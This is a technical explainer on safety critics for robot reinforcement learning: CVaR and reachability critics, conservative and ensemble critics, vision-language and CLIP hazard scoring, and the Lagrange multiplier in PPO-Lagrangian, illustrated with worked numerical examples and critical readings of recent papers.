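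Both versions also need a rule for handling random outcomes. Suppose the robot has committed to one of the two paths, the margin is −1 at each brush and −20 when the glass falls, and path B otherwise never has a margin below 2. The equation of Fisac and colleagues averages over next states, so path B gets $0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 \times (-20) = 0.9$, which is positive even though the glass may fall, while path A gets −1. Reachability theory often avoids this problem by assuming that an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbances within fixed limits, as Rao and colleagues also do. If those limits allow the opponent to knock the glass over, path B gets −20.

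### The cost of the worst attempts

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost in the worst share of attempts. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, define it for a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and a cumulative cost $C$ as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_u\left\{u + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-u,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

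With $\alpha = 0.95$, CVaR is the mean cost over the worst 5% of attempts. Every attempt on path A has a cost of 3, so its CVaR is 3. On path B, the worst 5% are exactly the attempts that break the glass, and its CVaR is 20. How the paths compare depends on the share of attempts averaged. On path B, the mean cost is 10 over the worst 10% of attempts and 3 over the worst third, the same as path A. Over any larger share, path B has the lower mean cost.

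To estimate CVaR, the critic has to predict the distribution of future cost as well as its mean. The recursion keeps its form but now equates whole distributions:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} c(s,a) + \gamma\, Z(s',a')$$

In practice the critic outputs $M$ quantiles $q_1, \dots, q_M$, costs that given shares of attempts stay below. Training compares each quantile with every quantile at the next step, through the errors

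$$\delta_{ij} = c + \gamma\, \bar q_j(s',a') - q_i(s,a)$$

For the 97.5% quantile, the loss weights an underestimate 39 times as heavily as an equally large overestimate, which pushes the estimate up until only 2.5% of outcomes lie above it. The mean of the top quantiles then approximates the CVaR. He and colleagues also give the critic the remaining cost budget as an input, because the same scene may call for more caution if the robot has already incurred a high cost.

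Tail estimates need a lot of data. If a critic has 20 quantiles, only one covers the worst 5% of outcomes, and only 50 of 1,000 recorded attempts bear on it directly. The evidence that tail estimates help is mixed. In simulated robot navigation, He and colleagues' method collided in 1.7% of runs, compared with 4.0% for RCPO, which limits average cost. But the spread between runs was larger than this difference, and RCPO had the lower average cost (1.17 against 1.52). Two other methods based on CVaR collided in 12% and 24% of runs, so measuring the tail is evidently not enough to keep collisions low.

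Caution about the tail can also stop the robot from doing anything. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid world with a choice much like the one between paths A and B. A short route has a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one, and a long route has a fixed, acceptable cost. An agent that considered only average cost took the short route. A risk-averse agent took neither, which the paper attributes to the agent overestimating the long route's cost before exploring it. The risk-averse agent found the long route when it explored using optimistic cost estimates while still learning a cautious policy.

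### Failure within half a second

All these critics look ahead without a fixed limit. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, ask only whether the robot will fail within the next $H$ steps. After each run, the algorithm labels every step with $y_t = 1$ if no failure followed within $H$ steps and 0 if one did. The critic outputs $p_t$, an estimate of the probability of staying safe, and training minimises a weighted classification loss:

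$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\big(y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\big)\Big]$$

Safe steps have weight 1, and a step that comes $n$ steps before a failure has weight $\gamma_{\text{label}}^{\,n}$, because it is less certain that failure was already unavoidable at an early step. The labels come directly from recordings, so this part of the loss has no recursion and the critic's errors do not feed back into its targets. Ju and colleagues add terms that discourage sudden changes in the critic's output between neighbouring steps and between similar states.

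In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, a horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious on unfamiliar ground, so it corrected the robot unnecessarily and sometimes lowered the success rate. Half a second may be enough to foresee a stumble, but a robot arm can create a hazard long before any harm occurs, for example by setting a glass down near the edge of a table.

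Suppose the accident on path B would happen at step 20 and the first brush on path A at step 30. Any violation counts as a failure. At the start of the attempt, with the robot committed to its path and no discounting, accurate critics would output:

| Quantity | Path A | Path B | Safer path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | 3 | 1 | B |
| Probability of any violation | 1 | 0.05 | B |
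| Worst margin, averaged over chance | −1 | 0.9 | B |
| Worst margin with the worst luck | −1 | −20 | A |
| Mean cost in the worst 5% of attempts | 3 | 20 | A |
| Probability of a violation within 25 steps | 0 | 0.05 | A |
| Probability of a violation within 50 steps | 1 | 0.05 | B |

Expected cost is probably the right measure when the robot risks only scuffing a bottle or breaking a cheap glass, but not when a rare accident could injure someone.

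### Where the critic sits in a VLA policy

A VLA policy works from images, so its critic needs an image encoder too. The critic can share the policy's encoder, which saves memory and computation, but training the critic then also changes the features the policy uses to compute its movements. Tayal and Nambi (2026) use separate encoders in *ShieldVLA*. The critic's encoder starts as a copy of the policy's where one is available, and they either freeze it or train it further, depending on the task. A small network then combines the image features with a numerical encoding of the proposed action and outputs a safety value. They train the critic with the discounted min-based equation, and the critic determines which kind of update the policy receives.

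The critic can be far smaller than the policy. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) use a critic that processes two camera views with a small frozen image network, combines the result with the robot's state and the action, and passes everything through two layers of 256 units. One evaluation took 2.6 milliseconds on their hardware.

A critic that takes the action as input can compare several proposals before the robot moves. Some algorithms need only $V_C(s)$, the expected cost from a state, which is easier to learn and does not take the action as input. They combine it with the costs recorded after each action to estimate that action's cost advantage. This is enough to train a policy with PPO, but not to reject an unsafe movement in advance. For a policy that outputs chunks of actions, the natural input is the whole chunk, because a critic that checks only the first movement would miss a collision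 later in the chunk.

The case for giving the critic the instruction as an input is less obvious. Tayal and Nambi's critic does not take it, which makes sense for a reachability critic, since whether an arm can still avoid a hot pan does not depend on the task. With continuous actions, however, their training target uses the policy's own next action instead of the best one, so the critic's estimate depends on what the policy will do, and therefore on the instruction. A hand moving towards a knife block is more likely to pick up a knife after "pass me the bread knife" than after "wipe the worktop", but without the instruction the critic can only average over the two cases.

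For the margins used in training, Tayal and Nambi rely on a vision-language model that rates each camera image.

### Failures are rare

If one step in 1,000 leads to a violation, a critic can be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting safety. As the policy improves, failures become rarer, and new experience may replace the earlier failures in the replay buffer. Ju and colleagues therefore keep safe and unsafe steps in separate buffers and draw a fixed share of each training batch from each buffer.

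Oversampling unsafe steps during training inflates the critic's risk estimates. Suppose 1% of all steps are unsafe, but they make up half of every training batch. Where the critic cannot distinguish safe steps from unsafe ones, it will learn to predict a 50% probability of failure instead of 1%. Its output can still rank situations by risk, but a threshold of 0.05 no longer corresponds to a 5% chance of failure until the critic is recalibrated on data with the original proportion of unsafe steps.

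In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how a critic performs when its training data contains no failures. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to compare two images from a robot's attempts and pick the one that shows more progress. One version was trained only on successful attempts. The other was also trained on pairs of a successful and a failed attempt that began from the same situation. The version trained only on successes was 26% less accurate at comparing a success with a failure. Across all pairs, its accuracy was 88.6%, against 93.6% for the other version, so overall accuracy alone would have hidden most of the problem.

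This critic estimates progress, not safety, but a safety critic should, if anything, depend more on failures, because it has to predict them. Generic failures may not be enough. Sudhakar and colleagues stress that each policy fails in its own ways, sometimes because the gripper is misaligned by a millimetre, and they collected failures from the policy they wanted to improve. The robot must therefore have accidents, or something close to them, before a safety critic can predict them.

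### The policy exploits optimistic errors

Even a critic trained on plenty of data makes errors, and the policy tends to favor actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Suppose ten possible movements all carry a 10% risk, and the critic's estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will on average be about 2%. If the robot chooses the movement with the lowest estimate, it picks the one whose risk the critic has underestimated most. Reinforcement learning does something similar over thousands of updates, because it makes actions with high reward and low estimated risk more likely. In a reachability critic, the problem starts during the critic's own training, because the maximum over next actions puts the most optimistic estimate into the training target, and the recursion carries it back to earlier steps.

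Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, counter this by making the critic overestimate risk on purpose. Their critic minimises

$$\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

The last term is the usual temporal-difference error on the recorded data $D$. The bracket lowers the estimates for actions in the data and raises them for actions that the current policy $\pi$ would choose in the same states. If the network could fit each action exactly, the result would be

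$$Q_C(s,a) = y + \eta\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\mu(a \mid s)$ is how often the action occurs in the data. Take a target of 0.10 and $\eta = 0.05$. If the policy chooses the action as often as the data contain it, the estimate stays at 0.10. If the policy chooses it 40% of the time and the data contain it only 10% of the time, the estimate rises to 0.25. So the critic adds a surcharge where the policy has moved away from the evidence. Estimates for actions that the policy has abandoned go down, but the average over the policy's own choices never does.

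Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this method in five simulated tasks, including an arm pushing a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot walking. Catastrophic failures during training fell by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, while task rewards were similar or better. Failures came close to zero earlier in training than with either an ensemble of ordinary critics or Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits expected cost at every update. Stricter limits on failures slowed learning. Even with a limit of zero, the robots failed quite often at first because the critic was still inaccurate. After about 500 episodes, average failures fell below the chosen limit. The method can keep the critic from underestimating the risk of unusual actions, but it can't teach the critic about a hazard that no episode has yet revealed.

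An ensemble is several critics trained from different random starting weights. Their risk estimates tend to be similar where training data is plentiful and to differ elsewhere, so the spread between estimates is a rough measure of uncertainty. A cautious designer can use the highest estimate or, as Ju and colleagues do, average several of the highest.

Shithil and Liu compared an ensemble with other kinds of critic on a real arm inserting a USB connector. All had to classify whole runs as safe or unsafe, both in familiar conditions and with added objects and rearranged cables. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe runs detected and the share of safe runs recognised as safe, so guessing scores 0.5:

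| Critic | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions | Time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | 0.70 | 0.58 | 2.4 ms |
| Dropout | 0.73 | 0.58 | 4.2 ms |
| Ensemble | 0.79 | 0.64 | 8.2 ms |
| Evidential, risk only | 0.66 | 0.59 | not given |
| Evidential, risk and uncertainty | 0.84 | 0.74 | 2.6 ms |

Dropout repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off. The evidential critic that Shithil and Liu propose makes one pass and outputs the parameters of a probability distribution over its risk estimate. The centre of the distribution is the estimated risk, and a wider distribution means less evidence supports that estimate. The critic flags an action if the risk is too high or the distribution is too wide.

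The two evidential rows show that nearly all the improvement came from treating "unknown" as "unsafe". The risk estimates alone were no better than those of an ordinary critic. The time saved matters less, because this robot made ten decisions a second and could easily have spared 8 milliseconds for an ensemble. No critic did well in changed conditions, where the ensemble detected 43% of the unsafe runs and the evidential critic detected 57%.

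### Data from other policies

Most critics predict the future under one particular policy, but their data often come from several. Srinivasan and colleagues describe how this can make a critic too pessimistic. Early in training, the robot acts almost at random, so random movements often follow even a careful one and cause an accident. A critic trained on the whole history will assign the careful movement a high risk, even though the current policy would continue safely from there. A critic can also be too optimistic. If careful operators collected the data, it will treat lifting a full pan as harmless, because the operators always moved slowly afterward, which a faster policy may not do.

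Srinivasan et al. train the critic on a smaller buffer of recent episodes, recorded while the critic was already screening the policy's actions. Tayal and Nambi keep updating their critic throughout fine-tuning so that it keeps pace with the policy. To check whether the policy meets its cost limit, He et al. use the costs measured in the latest episodes instead of the critic's predictions.

The problem also limits the theoretical guarantee. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that their method keeps the discounted failure probability below the limit during later training, but only if the critic is exact for the situations in its data and those data cover everything the robot will do. They also assume that a safe action always exists, and that any step that can lead to failure does so with a probability above the limit. Path B can violate this last assumption. If the limit is 0.2, a movement with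 a 5% chance of knocking over the glass can lead to failure, but with a probability below the limit. Srinivasan and colleagues did not enforce these assumptions in their experiments.

### What discounting hides

Discounting lowers a critic's estimates of distant harm, just as it weakens the cost limit. For the failure-probability critic, with $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.99$, a failure certain to happen in 161 steps has a value of 0.198, which satisfies a limit of 0.2. The estimate rises as the failure approaches, so the low early value does no harm if the robot can still change course later. It is more serious if the decisive mistake comes early, as when the robot lifts a heavy pot by one greasy handle and the grip gives way 16 seconds later.

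With the min-based equation, discounting can turn an unsafe state into an apparently safe one. Suppose the robot is 2 cm clear of a hot pan and stays so until an unavoidable violation of −1 cm in $k$ steps. The equation gives

$$V = 2 - 3\gamma^k$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this value turns negative 40 steps before the violation, so the warning comes 40 steps ahead. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it comes only three steps ahead. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises earlier discounted formulations for changing the original meaning in this way, and proposes a recursion that keeps the boundary between safe and unsafe states where the exact theory places it. In numerical experiments, the results closely matched exact solutions.

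A simpler remedy is to raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training. As Chen and colleagues note, this makes the values more accurate but weakens the very property that keeps learning stable. Their own method separates the two. It takes the worst margin actually recorded over the next $n$ steps and combines it with the critic's estimate for what comes after:

$$y = \min\{\,m_t,\ m_{t+1},\ \dots,\ m_{t+n-1},\ b\,\}$$

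The algorithm draws $n$ at random, with an average of 100 steps in the main setting. The term $b$ is the critic's estimate at step $t+n$, which the algorithm includes with a probability that falls as $n$ grows. A violation 60 steps ahead can therefore enter the target directly instead of propagating back one step per update. On simulated and real humanoid robots, this method located the boundary of the safe states and estimated margins better than one-step targets did. Those critics predicted falls and collisions during walking, and Chen and colleagues did not test them on manipulation from camera images.

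## Training a safety critic from camera images

Training a safety critic requires a cost or safety margin at every step, but outside a simulator a robot may have to estimate these from little more than its camera images. Some researchers therefore use a second model to estimate safety from each image, and train the critic on those estimates. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead predicts collision risk from the internal representations of a world model.

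The second model is useful even if it only detects collisions as they happen. It then does the job of a contact sensor, and the critic's recursion can still carry the risk back to earlier steps. A model that also detects danger a second or two before contact is more useful, because the critic can then learn from near misses as well as accidents. A model that detects neither collisions nor imminent danger gives the critic only noise to learn from.

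### From one label per episode to a margin for every frame

For ShieldVLA, Tayal and Nambi start with one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened, then use a vision-language model with frozen weights to estimate which frames were dangerous. In one simulated task, a small wheeled robot must drive to a coloured ball, but a cylinder blocks the direct path. They recorded 256 episodes of 100 steps and had the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B score all 25,600 images on five questions, from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous). The prompt describes what several score levels look like for each question.

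Suppose the cylinder is fairly close and near the centre of the image, with free floor on only one side:

| Question | Weight | Score | Reason for the score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity: how close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 | 0.6 | It fills a noticeable part of the image | 3.0 |
| Heading: is it in the robot's path? | 4 | 0.6 | It is near the centre of the image | 2.4 |
| Contact: is the robot touching it or about to? | 5 | 0.3 | It is about one robot length away | 1.5 |
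| Occlusion: could part of it be out of view? | 2 | 0.0 | It is fully visible | 0.0 |
| Clearance: how much room is left to steer around it? | 3 | 0.3 | One side is blocked and the other is clear | 0.9 |

The total is the frame's severity, $\rho = 7.8$ out of a possible 19. Tayal and Nambi set the weights by hand. To find out what severity counts as unsafe, they fit a logistic curve to the episode labels:

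$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \rho) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\rho+b)}}, \qquad \hat m = -(a\rho + b)$$

The fit determines $a$ and $b$, and $\hat m$ is the estimated safety margin. If $a = 0.5$ and $b = -5$, the frame above has a margin of 1.1 and a 25% probability of being unsafe. A few steps later, the cylinder dominates the image and the scores are 1, 1, 0.6, 0 and 0.6. The severity is now 13.8, the margin is −1.9 and the probability is 87%. The reachability critic's training target uses these margins instead of measured distances.

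The labels are the weak point because Tayal and Nambi copy each episode's label to all its frames. If the robot hits the cylinder at step 90, the first frame also counts as unsafe, even if nothing was near the robot. The fit has only two parameters, so it can't memorise such errors. It also can't correct the vision-language model's ranking of the frames as long as $a$ is positive, because it only rescales the scores and moves the zero point. If the model rates a harmless frame as more dangerous than a frame just before a crash, the margins will contain the same mistake. A reachability critic is sensitive to this because it values each step by the worst margin ahead, so one false alarm can lower the value of all the steps leading up to it.

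Tayal and Nambi use several questions because a single rating from 1 to 10 mixes different hazards and is inconsistent across scenes. Separate questions are also easier to fix. Tayal and Nambi collected pairs of frames in which the safe frame had scored as more dangerous than the unsafe one, then had a larger model propose new questions that would distinguish the two. It proposed one about the distance to the obstacle's edge and another about how far the obstacle overlaps the robot's footprint. Both largely repeat the proximity and contact questions, so their main effect may be to give closeness more weight.

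For the household tasks of Safety-CHORES, the questions are based on SafeVLA's five hazards. The model is told that the simulator has already detected a collision or safety violation and is asked how severe it is. It receives this prompt even with uneventful frames, which the wording does not fit. The model also cannot answer the blind-spot question from a single frame, because the answer depends on what the robot saw earlier.

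### A mixed result against a plain collision signal

To find out whether the scores were worth the trouble, Tayal and Nambi trained the same critic on a signal that was +1 in safe frames and −5 in a collision. Success here means reaching the goal without a violation, and cost is the average per episode:

| Task | Success, collision signal | Success, image scores | Cost, collision signal | Cost, image scores |
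|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, drive to a ball | 0.31 | **0.54** | **2.80** | 6.90 |
| Household robot, navigate | 0.65 | **0.68** | 1.60 | **1.44** |
| Household robot, fetch an object | **0.60** | 0.49 | 7.14 | **5.50** |
| Robot arm, reach past a cylinder | 0.25 | **0.45** | **1.20** | 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi conclude that the collision signal makes task performance collapse on three of the four tasks. The results for the wheeled robot and the arm support this, but the gap in household navigation is no larger than the variation between training runs. When the robot had to fetch an object, the collision signal gave the higher success rate. It also more than halved the cost for the wheeled robot and the arm. Tayal and Nambi attribute the lower success on those two tasks to the critic intervening too early, because the signal has no gradations away from the obstacle. Early intervention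 could also explain the lower cost, since a robot that stays farther from obstacles hits them less often.

The image scores were also compared with true distances in a simple car simulation viewed from above. Success was 0.32 with the scores and 0.38 with the distances, and cost was 1.30 and 1.13 respectively, so using the scores made the results only slightly worse. However, the car had one control and a few round obstacles, which is much simpler than a robot working in a cluttered kitchen.

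### Do the scores warn of contact?

A common measure for this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous frame scores as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On 160 images from the wheeled robot, Tayal and Nambi measured an AUROC of 0.512 in the period before contact with the five original questions, and 0.608 with the two added ones. If half of the images were dangerous, guessing would produce an AUROC between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of such samples. The first result is therefore indistinguishable from chance, and the second is only slightly better. The procedure also computes the second AUROC on the same set of images that supplied the pairs for the new questions.

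A smaller version of the scoring model, with 2 billion parameters, reached 0.500 and 0.550. With the original questions, it gave the same answer to all five for any given image. Yet the policy trained with it succeeded in 56% of episodes at a cost of 7.59, close to the 54% and 6.90 achieved with the larger model. SafeVLA achieved 34% and 14.6 on this task. Because a scorer barely better than guessing trained a policy nearly as good, much of the improvement over SafeVLA probably comes from something other than the scorer's accuracy, perhaps from how ShieldVLA updates the policy.

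Current vision-language models also struggle to recognise failures that have already happened. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested eleven of them on 250 images of failures and 250 of safe situations from a simulated robot arm. A failure was any disturbance of an object the robot had been told to avoid. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures and 95.2% of the safe images. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 85.6% of the failures but also classified almost two thirds of the safe images as failures. Qwen3-VL-8B, which ShieldVLA uses for its scores, classified all 500 images as safe, though it may still rank images usefully when it answers graded questions. Some of the failures are also hard to see in a single image, because a bottle that has moved 3 cm looks much like one that has always stood there. Tabbara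 and colleagues trained their own critic on the simulator's object positions rather than on a vision-language model's judgements.

Timing matters too. A warning that arrives as the gripper touches the glass is useless, and one that is always on is no better. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, define the minimum useful lead time for a robot moving at speed $v$ that can brake at a rate $a_{\text{brake}}$:

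$$T_{\text{required}} = T_{\text{reaction}} + \frac{v}{a_{\text{brake}}} + T_{\text{margin}}$$

A robot that drives at 1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and allows half a second for reaction and another half-second as a margin needs at least 1.5 seconds' warning. Farooq and colleagues count a warning that leaves less time as too late, and one that comes more than a set interval before that deadline as too early (they tried intervals of 1 to 5 seconds). They tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 34,912 frames from recorded drives, which they had labelled safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, mostly by distance. No model recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames in any configuration. Qwen2.5-VL classified the most frames correctly, but InternVL was better at early warning in several configurations, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model's warnings come in time.

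### Fewer catastrophes without foresight

CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, can score safety with less compute. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) added frozen CLIP scores to PPO-Lagrangian, which subtracts a weighted safety penalty from the reward and adjusts the weight during training. The scores came from four captions for safe situations and four for dangerous ones, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". The policy received a bonus when the image matched the safe captions well. The match with the danger captions, averaged over each round of 20,000 steps, was used in adjusting the penalty weight. The policies drove simulated cars using numerical sensor readings, so they were not VLA policies.

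An episode counted as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded four times the budget:

| Setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive, medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive, hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Bullet, car among hazards | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% |

The hard setting has the densest traffic and the largest map. The improvement there is statistically detectable, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points, but two sets of runs with identical configurations also differed by about 8 points. Some of the improvement may come from cars that hardly drove. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it. Results in the easy setting got worse, but Tetteh and Fleming did not find out why, and three runs are too few to establish a real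 decline.

The danger score had almost no effect on the Lagrange multiplier. It never contributed more than 0.005 to the update, while the gap between cost and budget was typically 15.2. Neither a larger weight nor a perfect hazard detector would have made the score work as a warning, because averaging over thousands of steps removes the information about when the danger appeared.

The bonus is applied at every step, so it could have given early warning of contact. To test this, Tetteh and Fleming used recordings from a simulated racing task and checked whether CLIP's scores were higher when contact followed within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (40 steps is 1.6 seconds). To pass, the scores had to reach an AUROC of 0.60 at 20 or 40 steps, a threshold set beforehand, and beat a count of the steps so far, which predicts contact slightly because contacts tend to come late in an episode. All 96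 AUROCs for the CLIP scores were between 0.149 and 0.497, below both chance and the step count. Tetteh and Fleming did not measure lead time in MetaDrive, where catastrophes had become less frequent.

### What the CLIP score was measuring

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the scores fell before contact, and a declining match between the image and the safe captions could itself be a warning. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) followed this up in October in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*. They scored recordings from racing policies that had never received the score, so it could not have influenced the driving. Their main measure was the match with the safe captions minus the match with the danger captions, converted into a confidence value.

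In 130 separate contacts, the confidence dropped about 20 steps, or 0.8 seconds, beforehand. It still dropped when they compared each moment with contact-free moments at a similar distance and angle from the nearest hazard. So the score did contain information about upcoming contacts, but further tests indicated that it came from something other than the hazard:

| Test | What a hazard detector should do | Result, in standard deviations |
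|---|---|---|
| Nearest hazard close or far away | React more to close hazards | −0.34 when close, −1.37 when far |
| Safe captions turned into their opposites | React the other way | −0.51, against −0.53 for the originals |
| Captions about fruit, a violinist, a mountain and a cat | Show no consistent reaction | +0.44 |
| All eight captions averaged, safe and dangerous together | Lose most of the effect | 73% of the effect remained |
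| Same moments seen from other cameras | React whenever the hazard is visible | A clear drop only in the driver's view |

All eight captions describe a car, most of them on a racetrack. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measured how closely the image resembled that scene. When a car has turned away from the track, its camera captures less of the track, and the car is also more likely to hit something soon. Even absurd captions such as "the racecar is made of cheese" gave a similar drop, though the data did not firmly establish this.

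A score like this can predict contact in one setting but not in another. In another simulated task, the score dropped with overhead images but not with images from the robot's own view. With overhead images from MetaDrive, it did not detectably drop before any of 416 contacts. The results also depended on the model. With the same captions, danger scores from a larger CLIP model rose before contact, as a hazard detector's should. Scores from Qwen2-VL-7B also rose, but less consistently. Tetteh and Fleming did not test whether those models were responding to the hazard.

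They also retrained policies in the hard MetaDrive setting to test whether the confidence value had to reflect the image. The catastrophe rate was 28.1% without CLIP, 19.2% with the real confidence values, 17.6% with a constant value, and 21.0% with values replayed from a different episode. The experiment was too small to show that the three CLIP versions are equally good. But a policy that received the same confidence at every step did at least as well in this test, so the drop in catastrophes is not evidence that CLIP recognised danger.

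### What to check before training on the labels

ShieldVLA uses a different kind of scorer, so the CLIP results do not show that its margins are wrong, but they do show which checks are missing. At a minimum, the labelling model must recognise violations when they happen, on images from the robot's own cameras and with a known rate of false alarms. Measuring the detection rate to within about six percentage points takes only 250 images of failures. The best model tested by Tabbara and colleagues missed nearly half of the failures. If a critic is trained on labels from a model like that, the labels will omit many of the events it is supposed to predict.

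If the labels are also meant to provide early warning, the score has to change early enough for the robot to react, in recordings from policies that were not trained on that score. It should predict contact better than elapsed time or simple movement in the image does. In *Beyond Behaviour* (2026), signals inside VLA models became more unusual as a video approached a dangerous moment, but controlling for motion and changes in appearance reduced the difference to about a third of its original size. The score should also depend on the hazard itself. Removing the wine glass from an otherwise identical scene should lower the estimated danger, and reversing the meaning of a question should reverse the answer.

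The last check compares policies trained with different critics. At the same task success rate, a critic trained on the real margins should produce a safer policy than one trained on a constant margin or on margins copied from another episode. ShieldVLA's published experiments include neither comparison.

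## Holding expected cost below the threshold with a Lagrange multiplier

A safety critic predicts how much cost an action will lead to, but it does not determine how much reward the robot should give up to avoid that cost. The usual method penalizes each unit of cost and adjusts the penalty during training until the average cost meets the threshold. The penalty per unit of cost is the Lagrange multiplier. SafeVLA is based on PPO-Lagrangian, the version of this method that trains the policy with PPO.

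### From a limit to a price

The CMDP asks for the highest expected reward $J_R(\pi)$ with an expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ of at most $d$. The Lagrangian puts both into one expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

and the constrained problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$$

This is the same problem because minimizing over $\lambda$ rules out any policy that exceeds the threshold. For such a policy, the bracket is positive, so increasing $\lambda$ lowers the expression without limit. For a policy that meets the threshold, the minimum is $J_R(\pi)$, at $\lambda = 0$. Maximizing over policies therefore selects the one with the highest reward among those that meet the threshold.

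This form is no easier to solve, but the reverse order is:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, $\lambda d$ is constant, so the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of $r_t - \lambda c_t$ at each step. The outer problem is to adjust $\lambda$, or one multiplier per constraint if there are several.

The comparison with fixed penalties used three kitchen policies: fast (9.5 points at a cost of 3), careful (8 at a cost of 1) and idle (0 at a cost of 0). With a threshold of 2, their Lagrangians are $9.5 - \lambda$, $8 + \lambda$ and $2\lambda$. The maximum of the three is smallest at $\lambda = 0.75$, where it equals 8.75. The best policy within the limit acts as fast half the time and careful half the time, and its reward is also 8.75. Maximizing over policies and minimizing over $\lambda$ therefore give the same answer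 in either order here.

### Two alternating updates

Solving the inner problem completely for every value of $\lambda$ would take far too long for a large policy. In practice, the algorithm collects a batch of episodes, improves the policy slightly with $\lambda$ fixed, adjusts $\lambda$ slightly, and repeats.

For the policy update, PPO uses a combined advantage in place of the reward advantage:

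$$A = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}$$

When the robot has just lifted the mug, moving straight towards the sink has a reward advantage of $+0.05$. Suppose the safety critic predicts a future cost of 0.3 for the straight path and 0.1 for the detour. If the policy is equally likely to choose either, the cost advantage of the straight path is $+0.1$. The numerator is then $0.05 - 0.1\lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is above 0.5, so PPO makes the detour more likely.

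The multiplier update uses $\hat J_C$, the average cost measured in the latest episodes:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha\,(\hat J_C - d)\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ determines how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the policy's expected cost is above the threshold and falls while it is below. It can't go below zero because a negative multiplier would reward the robot for causing harm.

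Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the policy updates at a similar size. Without it, a multiplier of 9 would make the cost term nine times as large as at a multiplier of 1. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) warns that such large changes can destabilise learning. With the division, the weights on reward and cost always add up to 1, so at $\lambda = 9$ they are 0.1 and 0.9. The division does not change the sign of the combined advantage, so it does not affect which actions training favours.

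Stooke and colleagues also train separate value networks for reward and cost. A single network could learn the value of $r_t - \lambda c_t$ directly, but its predictions would be out of date whenever the multiplier changed.

### Following the multiplier by hand

SafeVLA's settings make a convenient example. The threshold is 2.32, a fifth of the cost of 11.6 that a policy reached without a limit, and the step size is 0.035. If the multiplier starts at about zero, the first update raises it by

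$$0.035 \times (11.6 - 2.32) \approx 0.32$$

How quickly the cost responds depends on the robot and the task, so the rest of this example uses an invented rule. Suppose that at a multiplier of $\lambda$ the cost would eventually settle at $11.6 - 8\lambda$, or at zero if that is negative. Each update moves the cost a fifth of the way there. A constant multiplier of 1.16 would then hold the cost at 2.32.

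| After update | Multiplier | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 2.1 |
| 17 | 1.39 | 0.5 |
| 26 | 1.07 | 2.4 |
| 31 | 1.11 | 2.7 |

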